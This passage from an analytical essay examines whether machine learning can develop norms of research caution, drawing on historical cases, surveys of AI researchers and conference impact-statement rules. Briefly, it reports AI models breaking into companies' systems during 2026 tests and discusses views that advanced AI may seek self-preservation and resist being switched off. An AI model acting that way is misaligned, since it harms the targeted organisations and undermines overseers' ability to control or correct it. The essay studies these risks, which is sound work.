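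| Academic chemistry, 2008–14 | Safety agencies and prosecutors | Very large | Well understood | Yes | Funders could, but seldom did | Strong | Slight |
| Software flaws, since 1988 | Security researchers and CERT | Large and open | Specific flaws | Yes | No | Mostly against publishing | Strong |
| Cryptography, 1977–82 | The NSA | A few dozen people | Known mainly to the agency | None made public | Funders, partly | Strong | Growing |

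Harm was neither necessary nor sufficient for caution. Biologists stopped their work before any harm occurred, while chemists did not become much more careful even after a great deal of it. Restraint seems to have lasted where somebody controlled something researchers needed, such as journal space or grants. It also seems to have lasted where caution protected the people who practiced it or required them to give up very little, as it did for radiologists who worked behind screens and bug hunters who waited for credit. Mirror biology's history is too short to count as evidence either way.

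Firmer conclusions would need many more cases. Even if each of the seven conditions had only two values, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the table contains nine. Several conditions also tend to occur together. Small fields, for example, usually had little money at stake, so the cases cannot show which of the two made agreement easier.

### Why famous cases mislead

Asilomar is famous because scientists stopped some of their experiments. When colleagues dismiss a worry about an experiment, there is usually no conference for historians to write about. Suppose researchers raised 100 alarms and ten led to restraint. If historians remember eight of those ten but only five of the other 90, they will have 13 cases, and restraint will appear in 62 percent of them even though it followed only 10 percent of the alarms.

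Lists of scientific restraint leave out cases like the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) recount in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* that the researchers who reconstructed the virus published their work in 2005 and added a statement about its value for public health only late in revision. There may also be an opposite bias, since a scientist who quietly abandons a dangerous idea leaves no record. We know about John Dunning's agreement to keep fission quiet only because he wrote it in a notebook.

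A fair sample would select cases because a scientist gave a warning, regardless of what happened next. Researchers could search several decades of journal letters, advisory reports and conference minutes for every occasion when a scientist called a line of research hazardous, then draw cases at random. One group of readers would record the conditions, such as the size of the field and the money at stake, without knowing the outcome. Another would record whether anyone held back, for how long, and what they gave up by doing so. The sample would miss doubts that scientists kept private, but it would give a rough idea of how often warnings lead to restraint. Nobody appears to have done this on the necessary scale.

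### Which conditions machine learning shares

Machine learning resembles the more encouraging cases in some ways. Eminent researchers have warned of the dangers, as others did at Asilomar. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so an agreement among them would need few parties. Legislators are paying attention. Some of the hazards are also now as concrete as a software flaw. In 2026, for example, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests.

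The field as a whole is much less promising. It is enormous, and many groups can now afford to build small models. Editors have little control, because researchers can post papers and programs online without a journal. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* that biology's main preprint servers screen papers for dangerous material before posting them, while the server that robotics and AI researchers use does not. Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed extending biology's rules on dual-use research to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. But American biologists accept such rules largely because the government funds their work, whereas the leading AI companies fund their own.

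Commercial rivalry is also stronger in AI than in any case in the table except perhaps computer security, which is the closest match overall. The restraint that survived in computer security was a short, fixed delay, after which everyone could publish and take credit. A frontier AI company that gave up a model would sacrifice much more. It would also be protecting mostly strangers, and even radiologists, who were protecting themselves, took 25 years to adopt precautions.

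## What AI researchers say in surveys

Several teams have asked AI researchers what worries them and what they would do about it. Most respondents want more safety research and think that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the consequences, but they disagree about whether the field should slow down. Hardly anyone has asked respondents what they expect of one another, although a norm of caution depends on those expectations.

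### What worries them most

More than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026). In a 2023 survey, 35 percent preferred slower progress. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because the 2023 question was about AI as a whole and did not offer stopping as an answer, though opinion may well have moved that far in three years.

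A mid-2024 survey by a University College London team found AI researchers less worried. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and analysed 4,260 answers. About 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 3 percent named existential risk, such as human extinction. More named malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent) or misinformation (9 percent).

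The 3 percent figure counts only answers classed as existential risk. The team put worries about controlling AI, about superintelligent systems and about humans losing their power to decide into separate categories. Together with existential risk, these make up about 10 percent of answers, close to the share for malicious use. Respondents also had to name a single worry, so the figure leaves out anyone who takes extinction seriously but worries more about fraud.

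Other questions about catastrophe have produced much higher figures. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers who work on language technology whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36 percent agreed. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41 percent saw both the dangers and the benefits of AI as high, compared with 21 percent of the public.

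Two-thirds of respondents to the London survey thought that developers should be responsible for what their systems do once people use them. Yet most respondents also wanted advanced models to be open source, which usually means that anyone can download and alter them. A developer cannot take back a model released this way, so people who hold developers responsible may also oppose one of the main ways developers can act on that responsibility. Nearly a quarter of the worries concerned what users do with AI. O'Donovan and colleagues saw some evidence that researchers consider themselves responsible for the research and society responsible for its uses, a view that gives those who hold it little reason to hold back a result.

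People closer to the most advanced systems may be more worried. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Since 77 percent of the London respondents worked in universities or research organisations, their calm may partly reflect where they work. However, the interview study can't establish how common these views are, because it covered only 25 hand-picked people.

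### Safety research and the pace of progress

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace has led four since 2016. The largest published so far took place in October 2023 and is reported in a 2024 preprint by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It received answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Seventy percent thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did, compared with 49 percent in 2016 and 68 percent in 2022.

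In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 524 authors from two of the same conferences a similar question, and 68 percent wanted safety prioritised more. Nearly all of the increase therefore seems to have come between 2016 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed or the European Union proposed its AI Act, which makes external pressure an unlikely explanation. Campaigns such as Stuart Russell's open letter had begun by then, but researchers had also seen AI systems fail in embarrassing ways, and the surveys don't show how much each influenced them. The field was also growing quickly, so the increase may have come from newcomers who already held this view rather than from older researchers changing their minds.

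Respondents can favor more safety research without having to do it themselves. Grace and colleagues also gave respondents a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. In 2023, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

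They were divided on speed too. The survey asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 39 percent faster progress. Respondents were to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so nobody had to worry that a rival would carry on while they held back. Most of these researchers did not prefer a slowdown even if everyone took part, so they were not in an assurance game, and reassurance alone would not have slowed the field in 2023. They might still have supported a halt to particular hazardous experiments. If the survey from November 2026 is representative, a majority now prefers a general slowdown.

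AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in 2024. AlexChalk asked a question on a forum, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. They do not seem to have appeared.

### Sharing, review and refusing to take part

Zhang and colleagues asked most directly about the kinds of restraint that physicists and biologists have practised. Most of their respondents thought researchers should be encouraged to share every aspect of their work, as Robert Merton would have expected. About 84 percent said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 percent said the same of the trained model. Respondents thus expected openness least for the part that a stranger could most easily use, which left developers some room to withhold a model without offending their colleagues.

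Fifty-nine percent also supported review before publication for "work that has some chance of adverse impact". This is a fairly strong result for 2019, when most machine learning researchers had never experienced such a review. However, approving of review in general is easier than accepting a delay to one's own paper. For *Thorny Roses* (2023), Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and colleagues surveyed language-technology researchers about deliberate misuse and used the answers to write a definition of dual use and a checklist for their field.

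The respondents in 2019 felt most strongly about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without a human decision. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on them, while only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly or to the media. People don't reliably predict their own courage, though, and many of these respondents worked at universities that were unlikely to present them with that choice.

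Researchers seem more willing to accept safeguards than to give up a technology. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers about systems that might have experiences of their own, and received around 250 answers to each question. On average, the researchers favoured safeguards now, but they leaned against saying that developers should never build such systems, and more strongly against a government ban. The hazard is unusual, but the preference resembles that of the biologists at Asilomar, who agreed on containment so that they could resume their experiments.

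### Two clusters of opinion

Severin Field looked for the reasons behind these disagreements in a smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent also agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth held both opinions. Only 17 percent thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

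Field found two clusters of beliefs that tended to go together:

- AI as a controllable tool. People with this outlook thought that future systems would have no goals of their own and that humans could always switch off a badly behaved one. They generally wanted artificial general intelligence, defined in the survey as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, to arrive sooner.
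- AI as an uncontrollable agent. These respondents expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and gave safety research a higher priority.

The second group also knew more about safety research. A third of all respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on.

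Field concluded that communication about AI safety should start by explaining the basic concepts. That may help, but concern could lead to knowledge rather than the reverse, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read about safety. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme. They were the best informed and the most concerned, so they could account for part of the link between knowledge and concern.

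The 78 percent figure comes from 111 answers, so sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 70 to 86 percent. Only 18 respondents worked in industry, so a percentage for that group could be wrong by more than 20 points in either direction. The clusters are also loose tendencies, because Field counted two beliefs as connected if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the other. The survey is good evidence that researchers disagree partly about what kind of thing AI is, but it doesn't establish how many are on each side.

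### Who answers, and what they are asked

Most of the people these teams approached did not reply.

| Survey | When | People invited or eligible | Answers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 3,030 | 524 | 17% |
| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
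| Field | Published 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

The London team's reported response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey, whereas the table includes only the responses the team analysed.

A large sample does not solve this problem, because when few people respond, the majority view of the whole group depends mainly on how closely nonrespondents resemble respondents. If 15 percent of a group answer and 70 percent of those want more safety research, a majority of the whole group wants it only if at least 47 percent of those who did not answer agree. That seems likely, but the survey can't prove it. At the London survey's response rate, a view held by two-thirds of respondents is the majority view of the whole group only if at least about 49 percent of the others share it.

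Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect that people worried about extinction were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this fairly well. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm, yet they gave the same median probability of extinction or a similar disaster as the whole sample, 5 percent. This is weaker evidence about researchers who refused because they found the subject silly, although AI Impacts thinks there were few of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may have the opposite bias, with too many respondents who are optimistic about their field.

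The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised AI Impacts for asking about extinction in a way that promotes the idea. In 2023, the share of respondents who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance varied from 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question. The 51 percent figure came from a question about a failure to control AI causing these outcomes. A question about AI causing them in any way produced 47 percent, though the broader event must be at least as likely. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but respondents were evidently giving rough impressions.

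A forced choice can also make caution look more popular than it is. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of an AI association in which 77 percent preferred designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. Few people would defend an unacceptable profile, and the question left out what researchers would have to give up to achieve an acceptable one.

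Surveying specialists in AI risk avoids some of the guesswork, but they are a different group from AI researchers as a whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts, nearly all with at least two years of work on AI risk. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. Their judgment may be better informed, but it cannot show what an ordinary machine learning researcher would do.

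### From an opinion to a norm

Even with a perfect sample, these opinions would not show that a norm of caution exists. Cristina Bicchieri's account implies that researchers follow a norm because of what they think their colleagues do and expect, and sometimes because they would face consequences for breaking it. Field's respondents agreed that researchers *should* be concerned, but did not say whether they thought their colleagues agreed, or whether they would think less of someone who wasn't concerned.

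In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55 percent of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers might dismiss a colleague's warning for the same reason, and someone who expects that reaction may keep a worry private. However, the question was about people in general, and researchers might take a respected colleague more seriously than a member of the public.

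Michael and colleagues came closest to measuring what researchers believe about one another. They asked language-technology researchers to predict how the rest of the field would answer, and the predictions were often wrong. For example, respondents overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practical problems. These predictions were about opinions, though, and a study of norms would also need to ask about conduct, such as how many colleagues would delay releasing a hazardous model and how many would object if someone else released one without delay.

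The question about autonomous weapons comes closest to measuring what an employer would lose by going against its researchers. An employer who expected nearly a third of them to resign would have a strong reason to reconsider, even if the work were legal. None of these surveys asked whether researchers would resign over the release of a dangerous model or a skipped safety test.

Public commitments can reveal more than anonymous answers, because colleagues can see who has made them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support work on ways to slow AI development if necessary. A forum proposal from May of that year, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, goes further and suggests inviting company researchers to pledge to pause their work under certain conditions. If each researcher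 chose how many people had to join before their own pledge took effect, the choices would show how many others each needed to join them before they would stop.

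## Principles, training and conference rules meant to make machine learning more careful

Since 2009, several groups have tried to turn researchers' concern about AI into shared habits by organising meetings, writing principles, funding training and changing what authors must include in conference papers. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at a few large conferences, so one new rule can reach thousands of authors within a year. Such rules also allow a rough test of whether deliberate cultivation works, because readers can compare what authors wrote before a rule, under it and after the organisers relaxed it.

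### What influential papers valued

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 of the most highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. According to Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the team labelled more than 3,500 sentences by the values they expressed and noted whether each paper discussed possible harm. Two people labelled 40 percent of the papers, and their agreement scored 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

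*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that an early version of the study by Birhane and colleagues found the value of performance, meaning better results on a task, in 87 percent of the papers, more than any other value. In the version published in 2022, Birhane and colleagues reported that 15 percent of the papers connected the project to a need in society and 1 percent discussed its potential for harm.

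These figures describe what authors wrote, and some may have had worries they left out. Nobody had asked them to discuss harm, space was short, and many of the older papers presented methods with no obvious application. But a student who learned to write by imitating these papers would have found almost no examples of how to discuss a danger.

### Meetings and principles, 2009 to 2017

The first organisers followed an example from biology. In 2009, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), brought a panel on AI's long-term future to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The panel's chairs reported that members were generally sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively or that people would lose control of it on a large scale. Members saw value in more research on checking how complex systems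 behave, but unlike the biologists, the panel did not ask anyone to stop an experiment.

Raising the subject could still invite ridicule years later. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that critics were treating the debate as illegitimate, and that an American think tank had accused Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking of fear-mongering. Eden had been organising conference sessions on the topic since 2009, so he was hardly neutral. But if he described the reaction accurately, researchers with doubts had good reason to keep them private.

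A meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015 probably did more to make the subject respectable. The Future of Life Institute brought together AI researchers from universities and companies and people who had been warning about AI, many of them from outside the field. Many participants signed Stuart Russell's open letter. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for safety research. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants, and the institute divided about $7 million among 37 of them. The applications are the most measurable result of any of these meetings, because they show that hundreds of researchers were willing to propose safety projects when funding was available. But the grants funded additional work and did not require anyone to give up a line of research.

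Two years later, the institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar, which produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90 percent of the participants supported. One is that there should be a "culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among AI researchers and developers, and another is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

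Conn (2017), in *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, asked researchers and ethicists about the clause on research culture. All agreed with it, but several doubted it would work. Susan Craw, a computer scientist at Robert Gordon University, expected it to suit universities better than companies, which compete. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative for an engineering society, asked what the next step would be. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought AI had no single community that could share a culture, because its programmers, roboticists and data scientists came from separate fields.

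Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, gave the best argument for writing principles early. He wanted people to commit themselves "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise". Mirror biologists later benefited from acting early, but they had a specific thing to renounce. The Asilomar clause named no experiment, so a laboratory could endorse it without changing its plans. A 90 percent approval threshold also favours wording broad enough for nearly everyone to accept.

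Transparency can work against caution. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Conn that AI already had "quite remarkable norms" of cooperation and openness. He praised companies for publishing their research and thought this was becoming a norm that put pressure on more secretive firms. Robert Merton had found the same habit of openness throughout science. When developers began to withhold models two years later, they were departing from it.

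It is hard to identify a decision that the principles changed. Their main effect may have been to give researchers at rival companies a text they could quote, signed by their employers' leaders. Avin thought such researchers had some power to use it, because their skills were scarce enough that they could make demands about openness and the choice of projects as well as pay.

### Fellowships and courses

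Training programmes begin with newcomers, who have fewer habits to unlearn. BlueDot Impact, a British nonprofit, has taught an introductory AI safety course to thousands of people, mostly online. MATS, a fellowship based in Berkeley, pairs people early in their careers with experienced safety researchers for about ten weeks. Such teaching is a good example of what Seth Baum calls an intrinsic measure, and philanthropists worried about catastrophic risks have paid for much of it.

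In 2024, MATS surveyed participants from its first four rounds, and 72 (46 percent) replied. Of those who replied, 78 percent were working on AI alignment or on ways to control AI systems, and only one person was working on making AI more capable. Even if none of the others were doing safety research, the share would still be about 36 percent. This is a good result for a programme meant to supply safety researchers, but it is weaker evidence that the training changed anyone's attitude, because applicants already cared about the subject and the survey had no comparison group, such as people who had narrowly missed a place.

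Critics argue that this money has produced a separate community instead of changing the field. AI safety has its own online forums, career advisers, prize competitions and funders, so newcomers can build careers largely among people who share their concerns. Severin Field's survey partly supports this view. Many respondents barely knew the basic concepts of AI safety, and the best informed included a group mostly from one fellowship.

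The defenders' best reply is that many graduates join AI companies, universities or government bodies, where they can influence colleagues who would never take a safety course. ICML, a mainstream conference, now lists safety among the topics on which it invites papers. However, when an organisation hires safety specialists, other staff may leave caution to them, as they may leave legal questions to a legal department. A norm of caution has to influence the people who build the systems, and I know of no survey that compares the colleagues of fellowship graduates with similar researchers elsewhere.

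Some safety researchers have tried to reach the wider field by appealing to values it already holds. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that good datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) can make safety problems concrete and attract many researchers. Benchmarks give researchers a safety score to improve, which suits a field that prizes performance. Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn that safety research can backfire if it makes systems more capable, and they recommend judging work by how it changes the balance between safety and capability.

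They also devised "X-Risk Sheets", forms on which safety researchers explain how their paper bears on existential risk. They do not want every author to show a direct link between a project and a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, including poor safety culture and competitive pressure. The forms are for people who already work on safety, so reaching other researchers required a rule that applied to every paper.

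### From Hecht's proposal to a requirement

In March 2018, Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and colleagues proposed using peer review for this purpose. Authors would have to discuss both the positive and negative consequences of their work. Hecht did not want reviewers to reject a paper merely because its effects might be bad, only to insist that authors disclose those effects. The proposal therefore promoted candour more directly than restraint, although an author who has to describe a danger may reconsider creating it.

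Peer review was an attractive way to encourage caution because young machine learning researchers need conference papers to get jobs. Journal editors made secrecy work among American physicists in 1940 because every physicist needed them. But conferences have less control over what becomes public, because they let authors post papers online before review, as NeurIPS (2026) still does. The result may already be public even if the paper is rejected and its author loses the prestige of publication.

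NeurIPS adopted a version of Hecht's idea in 2020, when it received more than 9,000 submissions. Every paper had to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible benefits and harms. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them.

The conference also introduced an ethics review. Technical reviewers could flag papers, and those that were otherwise strong went to a group of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 papers reached the advisers. Four were rejected, and seven were accepted on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. With so few cases, the review can't have had much direct effect on a conference of this size, but other authors now knew that an ethical objection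 could get a good paper rejected.

### What authors wrote in 2020

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 90 percent of the papers included a real attempt, and the other 185 effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25 percent for theory papers and 2 percent for papers on applications, so most theorists wrote a statement even though the conference had given them an easy excuse not to.

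The statements were mostly brief, with an average of 169 words and a median of 138. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and the paper credited some authors mainly for this analysis. This statement alone raised the average for the 35 papers on language technology from 223 words to 340.

Authors seemed more willing to discuss benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement. They call this a crude measure, and it may be misleading in a field where researchers often write about false positives. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) provide better evidence from their reading of a sample of 300 statements. Some authors left out negative consequences, mentioned them only briefly or declared that there were none. The most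 common concerns were bias (24 percent of statements), robustness and reliability (21 percent) and privacy (19 percent), while only 6 percent mentioned labour.

These were mostly well-known problems. Authors may have listed them because they applied to the work, or because they knew an impact statement was supposed to mention them. Many authors also misunderstood the task. Some discussed only benefits, which American funding applications often ask for under the same name. Others wrote about effects on their technical field or considered only the next few months.

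A small survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault helps explain the results. The great majority of respondents had spent less than two hours on their statement, and almost half had spent less than one. Yet 16 percent had sought outside help, and some supporters of the rule said that thinking about the question was the most valuable part. The requirement evidently made a minority reflect seriously, but most others spent little time on it and had done the research before they started to write.

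### When statements became optional

In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. It included a question about whether authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts, and they could answer no. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit, although everyone received an extra page.

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found impact statements in 768 of them (32.9 percent). The table compares this result with the earlier ones.

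| Period | Rule | Papers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2019 (four years sampled) | None | 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML | 1% discussed potential harm |
| 2020 | Statement required | 1,898 NeurIPS papers | 90% attempted a statement |
| 2021 | Statement encouraged | 2,334 NeurIPS papers | 33% included a statement |

About two-thirds of authors appear to have stopped as soon as they could, while the other third kept up a habit that had hardly existed before. The share who continued may be higher, because the search may have missed discussions that used other words. Liu and colleagues read 12 of the papers that their program had passed over and found no such discussion, but a sample of 12 has about a 28 percent chance of missing a problem that affects one paper in ten. If the program had overlooked discussions in a tenth of the papers it passed over, the true share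 who continued would be about 40 percent.

Other differences make the third look more impressive than it is. Birhane's team counted only discussions of harm, whereas a 2021 paper could count as having a statement even if it only denied that harm was likely. The organisers had also relaxed the pressure on authors without ending it. The question was still on the checklist, and for the first time the conference could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. The result is therefore only a partial test of whether authors had made the norm their own.

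The remaining authors' statements were also less encouraging in content than in number. Liu and colleagues studied a random sample of 231 statements. In 14 percent, the authors attributed possible harm to malicious users, and in 18 percent to uses outside the intended setting. Others left the problem to practitioners, to future research or to their subfield as a whole. In only 26 statements did the authors propose a way to reduce a harm, and in only five did they describe one they had carried out. This fits O'Donovan and colleagues' finding that some researchers hold society responsible for what happens to their work.

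### What ethics reviewers asked for

Ethics reviewers had more power to change a paper than the statements did, but they generally used it gently. Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from 2021. Two-thirds of the reviews recommended adding material, such as a fuller discussion of misuse, and 6 percent recommended removing something. One reviewer wanted authors to drop experiments on predicting whether people were attractive, and another asked them to remove an example of an attack. The second request is the closest to the withholding that physicists practised. The organisers described the process as "educational, not prohibitive".

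In 58 percent of cases, authors were willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. They had an incentive to agree, since the conference had not yet decided whether to accept their papers. The reviews also come mostly from accepted papers. Ethics reviews of another 215 papers, which were rejected, remain private, so the toughest reviews may be missing.

Several reviewers excused a paper because its dangers were typical of its field. One noted that people could misuse a type of image generator, but didn't think the paper should be rejected for a concern that was not unique to it. That seems fair to the authors, since they did not invent image generators. But if every reviewer reasons this way, a whole line of research can advance without anyone deciding whether it should. In 1974, biologists avoided this problem by asking everyone to defer a class of experiments.

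### The rules in 2026

Other organisers soon copied NeurIPS. The computer vision conference CVPR adapted its ethics guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss consequences, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022). ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language technology conferences, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one, as did ICML with its 2023 guidelines. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) criticised conferences devoted to responsible AI for not yet requiring such statements, even though the requirement grew partly out of their community's work.

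The main conferences now ask for different things:

- NeurIPS makes its checklist compulsory but does not require a separate section on impact. Its code of ethics bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards.
- ICML requires an impact statement, but offers a stock version that authors may copy word for word. It says that the paper has many potential consequences and that none needs highlighting.
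- ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, has a code of ethics meant as a set of guiding principles instead of a prescriptive rule. For 2027, ICLR requires a section on how authors used AI to prepare their paper, which is mainly a matter of research integrity.

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML can only advise, but the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. NeurIPS can also investigate violations of its code after publication and withdraw a paper.

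These rules address identifiable harms better than the dangers of general progress. ICML's *Research Ethics* does not require authors to deal comprehensively with speculative misuse of general-purpose methods. Under the NeurIPS checklist, authors need not mention that a better way to train neural networks could help people make deepfakes faster. Without such a limit, every author would have to repeat the same warning. But general improvements also make the most capable systems possible, and no author has to account for their combined effect.

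### How one paper answered the question on safeguards

Price, Riva and colleagues completed the checklist for *CTF4Nuclear*, a May 2026 paper that presents datasets and tests for comparing machine learning methods that predict conditions inside nuclear reactors. They answered "No" to the question of whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, explaining that they considered their material benign and saw no high risk of misuse or dual use "at this time".

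Their judgement may well be right. The data come mainly from simulations of reactors designed for energy or research, and better monitoring could make reactors safer. However, the form's instructions say to answer "N/A" for papers that pose no such risk, so their "No" makes it appear that they released something risky without protection. Nobody seems to have corrected this in the posted version, and their explanation is only two sentences long. They did consider the question, which few authors in Birhane's sample appear to have done in print, but their answer rests on their opinion of their own work, and the biologists at Asilomar found their own work hard to judge.

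One example cannot show how authors usually answer, but it does show that an honest "No" does little harm to a paper's chances. The organisers intended this. NeurIPS tells reviewers that such an answer is typically not a reason to reject a paper and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harm. According to the checklist, individual acts of transparency help to develop the community's norms. The organisers are therefore deliberately cultivating a norm, and have chosen to protect honest answers even if careless authors face no penalty.

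### Stanford's condition on grants

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute objected from the start to the timing of impact statements. Its *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warned that the statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research, and argued that researchers should consider a project's consequences before they begin it.

In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues described Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who applied to a large AI grant programme at the university had to write about the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines read the statement and could ask for changes. The university released the money only when the researchers had completed the process.

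The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year. It most often raised concerns about possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, dual use and unrepresentative data. Of the 26 researchers who answered a survey question about the review's effect on their project, 58 percent said it had influenced the project's design. All respondents were willing to go through the review again.

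With so few answers, the true figure for influence could be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent. The respondents were also reporting their own behaviour to colleagues at their own university. Bernstein and his co-authors had helped create the scheme, and they did not measure whether the finished projects caused less harm than they otherwise would have. Still, changing a research plan is a better sign of caution than adding a paragraph to a finished paper, and the researchers' willingness to return suggests the condition caused little resentment.

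The scheme's power came from control over funding, as did the National Institutes of Health's power over recombinant DNA research. A university can impose the same condition on the grants it controls, but not on companies that pay for their own research.

### Box-ticking or the start of a habit?

In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Jessica Hullman (2024) says statements stay shallow because authors have little to gain from describing harm, do not know how reviewers will use what they write, and often lack training in social questions. Hullman, who worked on two of the studies of NeurIPS statements, suggests moving the discussion into the related work section. Authors would cite critics who had already studied the problem, and reviewers would treat a missing citation as they would any other.

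A reader objected that authors would copy the same few citations from paper to paper, regardless of their quality. This seems likely, since a focus on compliance did little for safety in academic chemistry. A form can even do harm if it leads researchers to think that someone has taken care of the risk.

Yet people can acquire a habit from a rule they first obeyed reluctantly. Biologists stopped sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth after the guidelines of the 1970s, and safer handling became ordinary laboratory practice. Unlike with impact statements, colleagues at the next bench could see who was breaking the rule, and following it protected the biologists themselves. An author who copies ICML's stock sentence into an impact statement breaks no rule, and any harm from the work will probably fall on strangers.

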